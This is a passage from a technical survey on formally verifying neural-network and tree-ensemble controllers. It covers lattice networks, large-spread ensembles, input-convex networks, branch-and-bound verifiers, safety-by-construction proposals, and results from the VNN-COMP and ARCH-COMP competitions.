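One group contains only the constant 0, and the other contains 2x − 1 and 3. ReLU units can compute minima and maxima, since min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b), so this is still a ReLU network. Every function a ReLU network can compute has a lattice form.

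A lattice network has all the linear pieces of its function in the first layer, where a checker can read them directly, whereas in an ordinary deep network the pieces result from the on/off patterns of many neurons. For example, the braking command can never change faster than the steepest of the three functions, whose slope is 2. Finding the maximum slope of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-hard.

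*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) uses this form to check one round of a closed loop with a linear plant. Two linear functions can change order only where they are equal. In the braking example, this happens at speeds 0.5 and 2, which divide the range from 0 to 5 into three stretches. Within each stretch the order stays the same, so a single function determines the command, and the next speed is a linear function of the current one. Two linear programs per stretch then find the lowest and highest next speed. Over the whole range, the next speed is between exactly 0 and 3.5. The checker in the previous section that treated the neurons as independent got −4.5 to 8.

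With N linear functions, there are about N²/2 boundaries where two functions are equal. If the plant has n state variables, these boundaries divide the state space into at most about N^(2n)/n! regions. For each region, solving 2n linear programs gives the range of each variable in the next state, and these ranges form the *bounding box* of the next states.

The time is polynomial in N for fixed n, but it contains the factor N^(2n+3). For N = 32 functions, that factor is about 3.4 × 10^10 with n = 2 state variables and 3.7 × 10^19 with n = 5. Computing the exact set of next states instead of its bounding box adds a factor whose exponent doubles with every extra state variable.

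No method can avoid the dependence on n altogether unless P = NP. The following argument, which is not in the paper, turns a formula into a lattice network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a group containing 1 − a for the literal "a" and a for "not a". The output is below ½ only if every group contains a value below ½. Since a and 1 − a cannot both be below ½, such inputs give a consistent truth assignment that makes every clause true. The output can therefore fall below ½ exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

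Checking an upper limit is much easier. The output exceeds 3 only if all the functions in some group exceed 3 for the same input, so one linear program per group is enough, however many inputs there are.

To check several rounds, Ferlez and Shoukry pass only the bounding box from each round to the next. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the boxes can become too large, like the loose bounds in the previous section. Over unlimited time, the problem is still undecidable because lattice networks can compute every function that other ReLU networks can.

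#### The comparison of 2022

Ferlez and Shoukry's tool, L-TLLBox, starts with one box around the current states and computes bounds on the command within it. If the bounds are too far apart, it halves the box in every dimension and repeats the process for each part. It does not usually go through every region. The bounds come from an earlier tool. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) found that tool to be 400 to 1,900 times as fast as general verifiers on lattice networks. The earlier tool accepts only lattice networks and only separate limits for each output.

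The 2022 experiment used 40 lattice networks with two inputs and one output, each paired with a random linear plant. Each tool had one processor core and up to four days to follow a loop for three rounds. L-TLLBox finished all 40. The general tool NNV finished the ten smallest networks, which had eight linear functions each, and one of the ten with 16. On that 16-function network, L-TLLBox took 25 seconds and NNV took 139,000 seconds (almost 39 hours). L-TLLBox was at least 32 times as fast on every network that both tools finished. Its final boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so some were less precise.

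These times are for 2022 tools, and general verifiers have since been entered in at least three more annual competitions. NNV also received the networks in an ordinary fully connected format, so it could not exploit the lattice form. Because the plants were random, the experiment does not show how well a lattice network controls a real machine.

#### The price in size

A lattice network may have to be far larger than an ordinary network that computes the same function. Two ReLU neurons can compute a "tent", which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Applying the tent 20 times in a row takes 40 neurons and produces a zigzag with 2^20 straight pieces, about a million. Each piece belongs to a different linear function, and a lattice network needs all of these functions in its first layer.

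The check therefore takes time polynomial in the size of the network, which may itself be exponentially large. Ferlez and colleagues did not study how hard it is to convert ordinary networks, and suggested designing controllers as lattice networks from the start. That makes sense if a good controller needs few linear pieces, as the braking controller does.

### Trees with thresholds far apart

A *decision tree* applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether feature 1 is at most 10, and ends at a leaf with an answer. A *tree ensemble* combines the answers of many trees, usually by majority vote. Calzavara and colleagues studied ensembles that sort inputs into two classes, such as spam and not spam. An ensemble is *robust* on an input if its answer is right and an attacker cannot change that answer by making small changes to the features.

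A single tree is easy to check. Each leaf corresponds to a range of values for every feature, so a checker can calculate how far the input would have to move to reach each wrong leaf. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. The problem is NP-complete for ensembles, because attacks on different trees may conflict. Suppose feature 1 has the value 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. If one tree gives the wrong answer at 10 or below and another gives it above 12, the attacker can mislead either tree but not both.

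A *large-spread* ensemble rules out such conflicts. If the attacker can change a feature by at most k, any two thresholds for that feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart. The attacker can then push the feature across a threshold in at most one tree, whatever the feature's value. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features, so they can be combined freely.

The checker finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size, and adds up their sizes, starting with the smallest, until the attacks cover a majority of the trees. The ensemble is robust if the total exceeds the attacker's limit. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + m log m) steps.

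This condition is looser than reading each input once. A large-spread ensemble may test the same feature in many trees, as long as an attacker who changes that feature from any given value can affect at most one of them. The ensemble resembles a read-once program only near a particular input.

For that reason, the fast check does not extend to questions about all inputs. A formula can again be turned into an ensemble, with one tree per clause that answers "yes" if the clause is true. A tree tests the literal "a" by checking whether a feature is above some threshold, and "not a" by checking whether it is at or below another. If every threshold for "not a" is lower than every threshold for "a", no value can satisfy both. The thresholds can all be different and far enough apart for a small k. If the formula has m clauses, adding m − 1 trees that always answer "no" means that "yes" wins the vote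 only if all m clause trees answer "yes". Deciding whether any input leads to "yes" is therefore NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. This matters for a controller because it has to be safe in every state it may reach, not only near a list of test inputs.

#### What the condition costs

Ordinary training does not produce large-spread ensembles. In Calzavara and colleagues' tests, any two trees from an ordinary random forest violated the condition, because trees tend to use the same important features with the same thresholds. Choosing a large-spread subset of a given size from a forest is NP-hard, so their training method selects trees with few conflicts and then moves the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. The method can fail to find an ensemble, but any ensemble it finds satisfies the condition.

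These are the results for 101 trees and the largest attack tested on each dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

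Robustness is the share of test inputs on which the ensemble is robust, and the ± marks inputs that the general verifier SILVA could not decide in time. Accuracy did not fall on the digits, but the malware detector's error rate rose from 2 to 12 percent. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy acceptable.

Checking became much faster. For the digits, SILVA took 22,220 seconds to check the ordinary ensemble with a limit of two minutes per image, and it left 168 images undecided. With a ten-minute limit, it still left 166 undecided. The specialised checker decided every image for the large-spread ensemble in 129 seconds.

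#### Trees that add up scores

In a *boosted* ensemble, each tree outputs a score and the sum decides the answer. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) extended the large-spread condition to these models. If the attacker may change every feature by up to k, the check takes linear time, because the attacker can choose the most damaging reachable leaf in every tree and the checker adds up the damage.

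If the total size of the attacker's changes is limited, the problem is NP-hard again. Suppose three trees each test a different feature, and misleading them takes changes of about 3, 5 and 6, which shift the score by the same amounts. An attacker who needs a shift of 9 and has a limit of 9 can mislead the first and third trees. If the shift and the limit are both 10, no combination works. The attacker has to decide whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

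In this example, each feature appears in only one tree and each tree contains only one test, so allowing each input to be read only once would not make checking easier. The shared budget still links the trees. However, the problem is hard only when the numbers are large. A method that fills in a table of all possible budgets works well if, for example, the attacker may change at most three features.

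The boosted models lost less accuracy, perhaps because each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Their accuracy stayed the same for attackers who could change every feature, and fell by at most 0.03 for the others. For 500 clothing images and the largest attack that could change every feature, SILVA took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size, while the new checker took 4 seconds on the large-spread one. On the digits, SILVA was as fast or faster, and in one case took 1 second where the new checker took 13. Calzavara and colleagues could not clearly explain this, but noted that NP-hard problems can be easy in particular cases.

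### Input-convex networks

An *input-convex network* may have weights of any sign in its first layer but only non-negative weights after that. This makes its output a *convex* function, so its graph never bends downwards.

The checker can find the lowest output of such a network by solving one linear program, however many neurons are unstable. It replaces each equation h = max(0, z) with the two conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These allow h to be too large, but a larger h can never lower the output because all later weights are non-negative. The minimum is therefore correct, and the checker doesn't have to guess which neurons are on or off.

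The highest output is harder to find. Suppose each input assigns a person to team 0 or team 1, and the network adds up |a − b| for every pair of rivals a and b. Each term is max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a), so the network is input-convex. Its highest output is the largest number of rival pairs that can be split between the teams, which is NP-hard to compute. But if each input has its own range, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the input region. With five inputs, the region has only 32 corners, and running the network on each of them finds the highest output.

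Froese and colleagues obtained a similar result for the *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how fast the output can change. For an input-convex network with d inputs, their method needs only 2d linear programs if the inputs may change by up to 1 in total, but 2^d if every input may change by up to 1 at once. For ordinary networks with two hidden layers, even estimating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

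A checker can recognise an input-convex network by the signs of its weights. Some networks without this form also compute convex functions. Identifying them takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, but Froese and colleagues proved that it is hard once there are two.

Many controllers cannot be convex. The braking command rises with speed until it levels off at 3, when the speed is 2, so its graph bends downwards there. Any actuator with a maximum force produces such a bend. Subtracting one input-convex network from another would allow these bends, but such differences can represent every function a ReLU network can, so the fast check for the minimum no longer works.

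### Copying a network into a tree

An engineer who has already trained a neural controller can also train a decision tree to imitate it, which is a form of *distillation*. Here is a tree with five leaves that imitates the braking network:

| Speed x | Command | Next speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | x |
| above 0.5, up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| above 1, up to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| above 1.5, up to 2 | 2.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
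| above 2, up to 5 | 3 | 0.5 to 3.5 |

Checking each row once proves that the speed always stays between 0 and 5. In general, checking an invariant for a tree controller and a linear plant takes a few linear programs per leaf, provided that linear inequalities describe the invariant.

The tree's commands differ from the network's by up to 0.5. The tree brings a vehicle that starts at a speed above 0.5 to a speed between 0.25 and 0.5, whereas the network would bring it to exactly 0.5. Adding leaves reduces the error, but with five inputs, halving the width of every range can take 32 times as many leaves.

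The best-known method of this kind is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018. A decision tree trained only on the network's own runs may fail once a mistake takes it into an unfamiliar state. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, and retrains the tree on those actions. It gives more weight to states in which a wrong action would do more harm. The trees performed as well as the original networks on Pong and on balancing a pole on a cart. For a simplified version of Pong, the researchers proved that their tree never loses.

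Those tasks have few state variables, which suits a tree. As with a pruned copy, the proof covers only the tree, so the engineer has to deploy the tree itself and accept any loss in performance.

### Safety by construction

Some researchers want to apply the same principle to advanced AI in general. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, start from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test of whether an AI system's outputs are always acceptable. They point out that a designer can still build an unlimited number of acceptable systems by starting with components proved acceptable and combining them only in ways that preserve this property.

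Their simplest construction puts a filter after the model. A *judge function* classifies each output as acceptable or unacceptable, given the input, and the filter replaces unacceptable outputs with a harmless default. Every output that leaves the system is then acceptable by definition, even if nobody understands the model.

The construction requires the model to halt, because otherwise the judge would never receive an output. Melo and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems always halt, for example by using a step counter. They argue that halting also makes other properties decidable.

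Knowing that a program always halts does not make its other properties decidable. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program A for n steps, and output 1 if A has stopped by then and 0 if not. This program always halts, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when A never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every A. Such properties become decidable if the inputs also have a bounded length, as in the feed-forward networks that Melo and colleagues use as an example.

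Even then, a decidable check may not be feasible. They acknowledge this, but suggest 2^80 steps as a tractable limit, which would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second. Instruction sequences also always halt, yet checking them is still co-NP-complete.

The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). The preprint is more cautious and describes decidability as a starting point, not a solution to the alignment problem.

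Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems if it must be fast, never be wrong and recognise every safe system. This applies even to finite hardware if a single algorithm has to cover machines of every size. But the theorem no longer applies if a designer gives up one of these requirements. A designer who builds only systems of a checkable kind does not need an algorithm that recognises every safe system.

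#### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader programme called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The AI system can belong to any class, as long as it comes with such a proof.

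The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started a research programme along these lines. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas. The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop a general-purpose workflow for this purpose. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has since cancelled that part and now concentrates on mathematical tools for assurance. In a programme update, ARIA said it expected the first uses to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

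In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that it did this because AI may change society sooner than expected, so the programme needed results sooner, and because feedback is much faster in information technology. It did not present the change as a failure of the theory. It also pointed to an American defence programme that showed a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure, and suggested that AI could make such verification faster and cheaper. It is easier to prove things about software than about a power grid or a hospital, because software's behaviour depends much less on an uncertain model of the physical world.

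#### Capability

One objection is that checkable systems will be too weak to compete. The evidence so far is mixed, since large-spread ensembles lost between zero and ten percentage points of accuracy. It also comes from small models, and nobody has shown that a system as capable as a large language model can belong to any of the classes above.

A possible reply is that only a small part of the system has to be checkable. In the braking example, a filter could accept a command from any network, however large, if the next speed would be between 0 and 5. Otherwise it would send the command 0, which leaves the speed unchanged. By induction, the vehicle never goes backwards or faster than 5. The filter needs only one calculation per round, and nobody has to check the network.

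This works because a safe default exists in every permitted state. A fixed-wing aircraft has no command that keeps it in place, so its designers would first have to find a set of states from which some manoeuvre always keeps it safe. They would again have to find an invariant, although the network would no longer make that harder.

#### Specifications

The filter would also accept a network that always sends the command 0 and never slows the vehicle down. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is likewise immune to attack but useless. A proof establishes only what the specification requires, and Melo and colleagues say the judge function is the main practical difficulty of their proposal.

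A modest specification can still be valuable for a narrow task, as the limit on drug concentration is for the antibiotic controller. A judge function for a general assistant is much harder to write, because it would have to recognise harmful advice on any subject. Judging outputs one at a time can also miss faults that appear only over many steps, as in the braking example.

#### Models of the world

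A proof about a physical system also depends on the model of that system. On a downhill road, a command of 0 would let the vehicle gain speed, so the filter's guarantee would fail near the upper limit. The designer can include slopes up to a certain angle in the model, but the filter then has to be more cautious, and its default command has to brake hard enough for the steepest of those slopes.

No model includes everything, so as a further safeguard, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the speed differs from the prediction by more than the model allows, the system can switch to a simple backup controller, such as one that applies the emergency brake. This helps only if the monitor detects the error while the backup can still bring the vehicle to a safe state, and proving that it will also requires assumptions about the world.

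## Verifying trained controllers without special structure

Most trained controllers don't belong to any of the classes in the previous section. Proving a property of such a controller requires a general verifier, which accepts a wide range of networks but may run out of time.

### Bound, split, repeat

Most of the strongest complete verifiers use *branch and bound*:

1. Try some promising inputs. If one of them is a counterexample, the property is false.
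2. Compute a range for every neuron and for the output. If the output's range misses the bad region, the property is true.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. Go back to step 2 for each case.

The ranges must contain every value that can occur, so ranges that are too wide cause extra splitting but never a false proof.

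*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes three ways to compute the ranges. The braking network illustrates all three. Its neurons are h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and its command is h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose the speed x is between 0 and 5 and a command of 3.5 or more is bad. The command's true maximum is 3.

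The method that requires the least computation uses intervals. Here h₁ is between 0 and 9 and h₂ is between 0 and 3, so the command can be at most 9. This bound is loose because it combines the highest h₁, which occurs at speed 5, with the lowest h₂, which occurs at speeds up to 2.

The second method, CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. An unstable neuron has a graph with a bend, and CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines. Between speeds 0 and 5, h₁ is never above 1.8x and h₂ is never below x − 2. The command is therefore at most 1.8x − 2(x − 2) = 4 − 0.2x, which is at most 4.

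The third method, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines. Any line s(x − 2) with s between 0 and 1 stays below h₂. With s = 0.9, the terms in x cancel and the bound falls to 3.6.

If the bad region started at 3.7, the proof would now be finished without any splitting. Since it starts at 3.5, the verifier splits on h₂:

- If h₂ is off, the speed is at most 2 and the command equals h₁, which is at most 3.
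- If h₂ is on, the speed is at least 2, so h₁ is on too. The command is then (2x − 1) − 2(x − 2) = 3.

The verifier needs to check only two cases, although two unstable neurons allow four activation patterns. In the first case, h₁ is still unstable, but its range already rules out a bad command, so the verifier never splits on it.

The verifier α,β-CROWN builds the conditions from each split into the bounds, so it does not have to solve a linear program for every case. A graphics processor can then handle thousands of cases at once, but its memory becomes a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent for wide networks, but during branch and bound the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

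A verifier can also split the input ranges when a network has few inputs, as many controllers do. Halving the range of speeds, for example, can settle many neurons at once.

### Results for networks alone

The annual competition VNN-COMP runs verifiers on the same queries, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

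The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 queries (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Subject of the queries | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per query | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
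| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 6 | 275 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | about 10 min | 32 of 32 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
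| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |

Verifiers did best on networks with few inputs. The winner settled 390 of 391 queries in the main benchmarks whose networks all have at most six inputs. Twelve of the 391 queries were about safety certificates for control tasks, and half of those certificates turned out to be wrong.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a few pixels. It failed on many queries about transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. For the traffic sign classifiers, all 36 answers were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

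Four general verifiers settled all the queries about lattice networks, so checking a single pass through a lattice network of this size no longer requires a specialised tool. The 2022 comparison was a different test, in which the tools had to follow a loop for three rounds.

One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The three best tools proved all 139, so splitting accounts for most of the proofs even on these small networks.

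The share of queries that a tool settles also depends on who chose them. The proposer of one benchmark first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and about 5 percent timed out. The proposer then selected 60 of these queries, more than half of which had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. In the competition, which had a shorter time limit, α,β-CROWN settled 63 percent of the selected queries.

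#### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one and NeuralSAT gave 94. Agate gave 955, after a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

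Some benchmarks therefore use queries with known answers. In one, the proposers hid counterexamples that the usual search methods have trouble finding, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers out of 60. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

### Following a set around the loop

Most general tools verify a closed loop by *set propagation*. The tool starts with the set of all initial states. It computes a set that contains every command the network might give, then a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats this for each round. If none of the sets of states touches the bad region, the loop is safe for that many rounds.

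In the braking example, the next speed is x − ½h₁ + h₂. Treating the neurons as independent gave an upper limit of 8 after one round and 14 after two. Straight-line bounds do much better. Since h₁ is at least 2x − 1 and h₂ is at most 0.6x between speeds 0 and 5, the next speed is at most

x − (x − 0.5) + 0.6x = 0.6x + 0.5,

which is at most 3.5. Repeating the calculation for speeds up to 3.5 gives a limit of 2, and then 0.5. These are the true maxima, and the tool did not have to split any neuron.

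With several state variables, the shape of the sets matters too. Suppose the plant rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees around the origin in every round. Rotating an upright square doesn't change its size, but the smallest upright square that contains the result is about 1.41 times as wide. A tool that stores only upright boxes therefore widens the box by this factor in every round, and after 20 rounds the box is 1,024 times too wide.

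This is called the *wrapping effect*, and it also occurs inside deep networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the neurons in two image classifiers. Compared with full CROWN, this shifted the output bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Closed-loop tools therefore use shapes that record how the variables depend on one another. CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which describe each variable as a polynomial in a shared list of unknowns. Other tools use *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with an added error range. But each round makes the exact description more complicated, so the tool has to simplify it, and the error from simplifying carries into the next round.

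Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables.

### Results for closed loops

The ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

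| Task | State variables | Rounds | Tools that proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | all four, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | all four, in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | none |
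| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | none for the full initial set |

Some benchmarks include several controllers or scenarios, so there are 23 cases in total. At least one tool proved or disproved 21 of them. The two open cases are the last two in the table.

In the docking task, simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set that CORA computes "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, so the safe region has a curved boundary. JuliaReach proved the property with the range of initial velocities halved.

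The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over the 500 rounds in a ten-second run. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each initial variable to 40 percent of its original size.

Training can make a controller much easier to check. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but CORA took 412 seconds to check the ordinary one and 2.3 seconds to check the one trained on sets of states. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the other.

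The verdict can also depend on how the tool models the control loop. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, and it found a violation in that model.

The 2026 edition reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved cases hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time for one double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

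A newer tool, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that, on discrete-time versions of these benchmarks, CLIPPER solved two of the largest cases, an airplane with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with six, which CORA left undecided. CORA was faster on two other tasks. The paper notes that a tool's performance in continuous time may not carry over to discrete time.

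### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones described earlier, uses 45 networks to choose among five turn commands. Researchers trained the networks to replace a large table that stored an early prototype's advice. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the encounter. It has one output for each command, and the system chooses the command with the lowest output.

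In 2017, Katz and colleagues used their verifier Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property requires a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, making 186 queries. Early verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled every query in under two minutes. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

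None of the ten properties rules out a collision, because each concerns a single piece of advice. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole control loop. They rounded the states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions, refining the grid whenever the result was unclear. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original system, without rounding, leads to a collision.

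ARCH-COMP includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each. In the benchmark, an intruder is about 130 feet below a descending aircraft, and they must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The verdict depends on the initial rate of descent and on how the pilot carries out the advice:

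| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

At 28.5 feet per second, no advice could have helped, so a better network would fail too. The following calculation is not in the report. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the pilot applies it immediately and the aircraft starts 133 feet above the intruder, the gap is only about 97 feet after two seconds.

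At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with another. A proof about the networks alone cannot reveal either problem, because one comes from the initial state and the other from the pilot's response.

### Real-number proofs and the code that runs

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed code uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. As a result, the order of additions can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore still gives 16,777,216, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. The standard file format for networks, ONNX, does not fix the order of operations, so the same file can give different outputs on different machines.

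*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x in real-number arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Rounding could likewise make a controller brake less at a higher speed when it runs as code, even if a proof using real numbers rules this out.

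A real-number proof can still cover the code if it leaves enough margin. If the command is at most 3 in exact arithmetic and rounding changes it by at most 0.01, the code never outputs more than 3.01. To use this argument, the engineer needs a reliable bound on the rounding error for the particular code and processor. Verifiers also round their own calculations, which can invalidate a proof if they do not allow for it. PyRAT's developers report that it allows for this rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

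Rounding also makes verification competitions hard to judge. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that missed the specified conditions by a small amount. Suppose a network's highest output is 2.99995 and the bad region starts at 3. One tool could correctly prove safety while another received credit for a counterexample. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specified input constraints exactly. An output that misses the bad region by at most 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

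#### Software verifiers on network code

Another approach is to verify the code itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists general software verifiers, such as CBMC and ESBMC, among the existing kinds of verification tool. These verifiers account for the rounding of each operation, so their proofs would apply to the program that runs.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe. The programs ranged from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

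The right answers came from several methods. A function with one 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Of 58 properties of standard functions such as sine and square root, 16 failed in 32-bit arithmetic. Other networks were built to have known answers, for example by encoding formulas already known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

Two groups of programs came from an earlier VNN-COMP, where verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 properties. Manino and colleagues ran those counterexamples through the C code and removed the two properties for which they could not reproduce any violation. They had to rely on the real-number verifiers for the safe programs in these groups.

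On average, the software verifiers gave the right answer for 11 percent of the programs, a wrong answer for 3 percent, and no answer for the rest. About one in five of their answers was therefore wrong, which makes these tools unsuitable as the only evidence that a controller is safe. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs call C's standard math library, which the verifiers do not fully support, but supplying code for the missing functions did not visibly improve the results.

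Most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the researchers released an earlier version of the benchmark. The main experiments used the 2024 versions of the tools, which have improved unevenly since. The larger benchmark, released in late 2025, has had a more moderate effect so far.

### Why practice can beat the worst case

Hardness proofs use networks whose weights are chosen to encode a difficult search problem. Training doesn't aim for this, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. Good bounds show that many neurons stay active or stay inactive across the inputs being checked, and rough bounds are enough to prove safety if the output stays far from the unsafe region. Unsafe networks often have counterexamples that a simple search finds quickly. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples without any splitting, while the winner found 1,182.

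Verifiers also did well on networks that do encode a search. One benchmark has 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, much as the NP-hardness proof does, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. Four verifiers settled all 100 queries, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. This is consistent with the hardness result, which also covers much longer formulas and ones designed to be difficult. Modern SAT solvers also handle random formulas of the benchmark's size easily.

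Another benchmark contains original networks and versions rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 queries about these networks, but PyRAT settled only 94 and Bright only 82. How hard a network is to check therefore depends partly on how it expresses its function, as is also true of instruction sequences that are longer than necessary.

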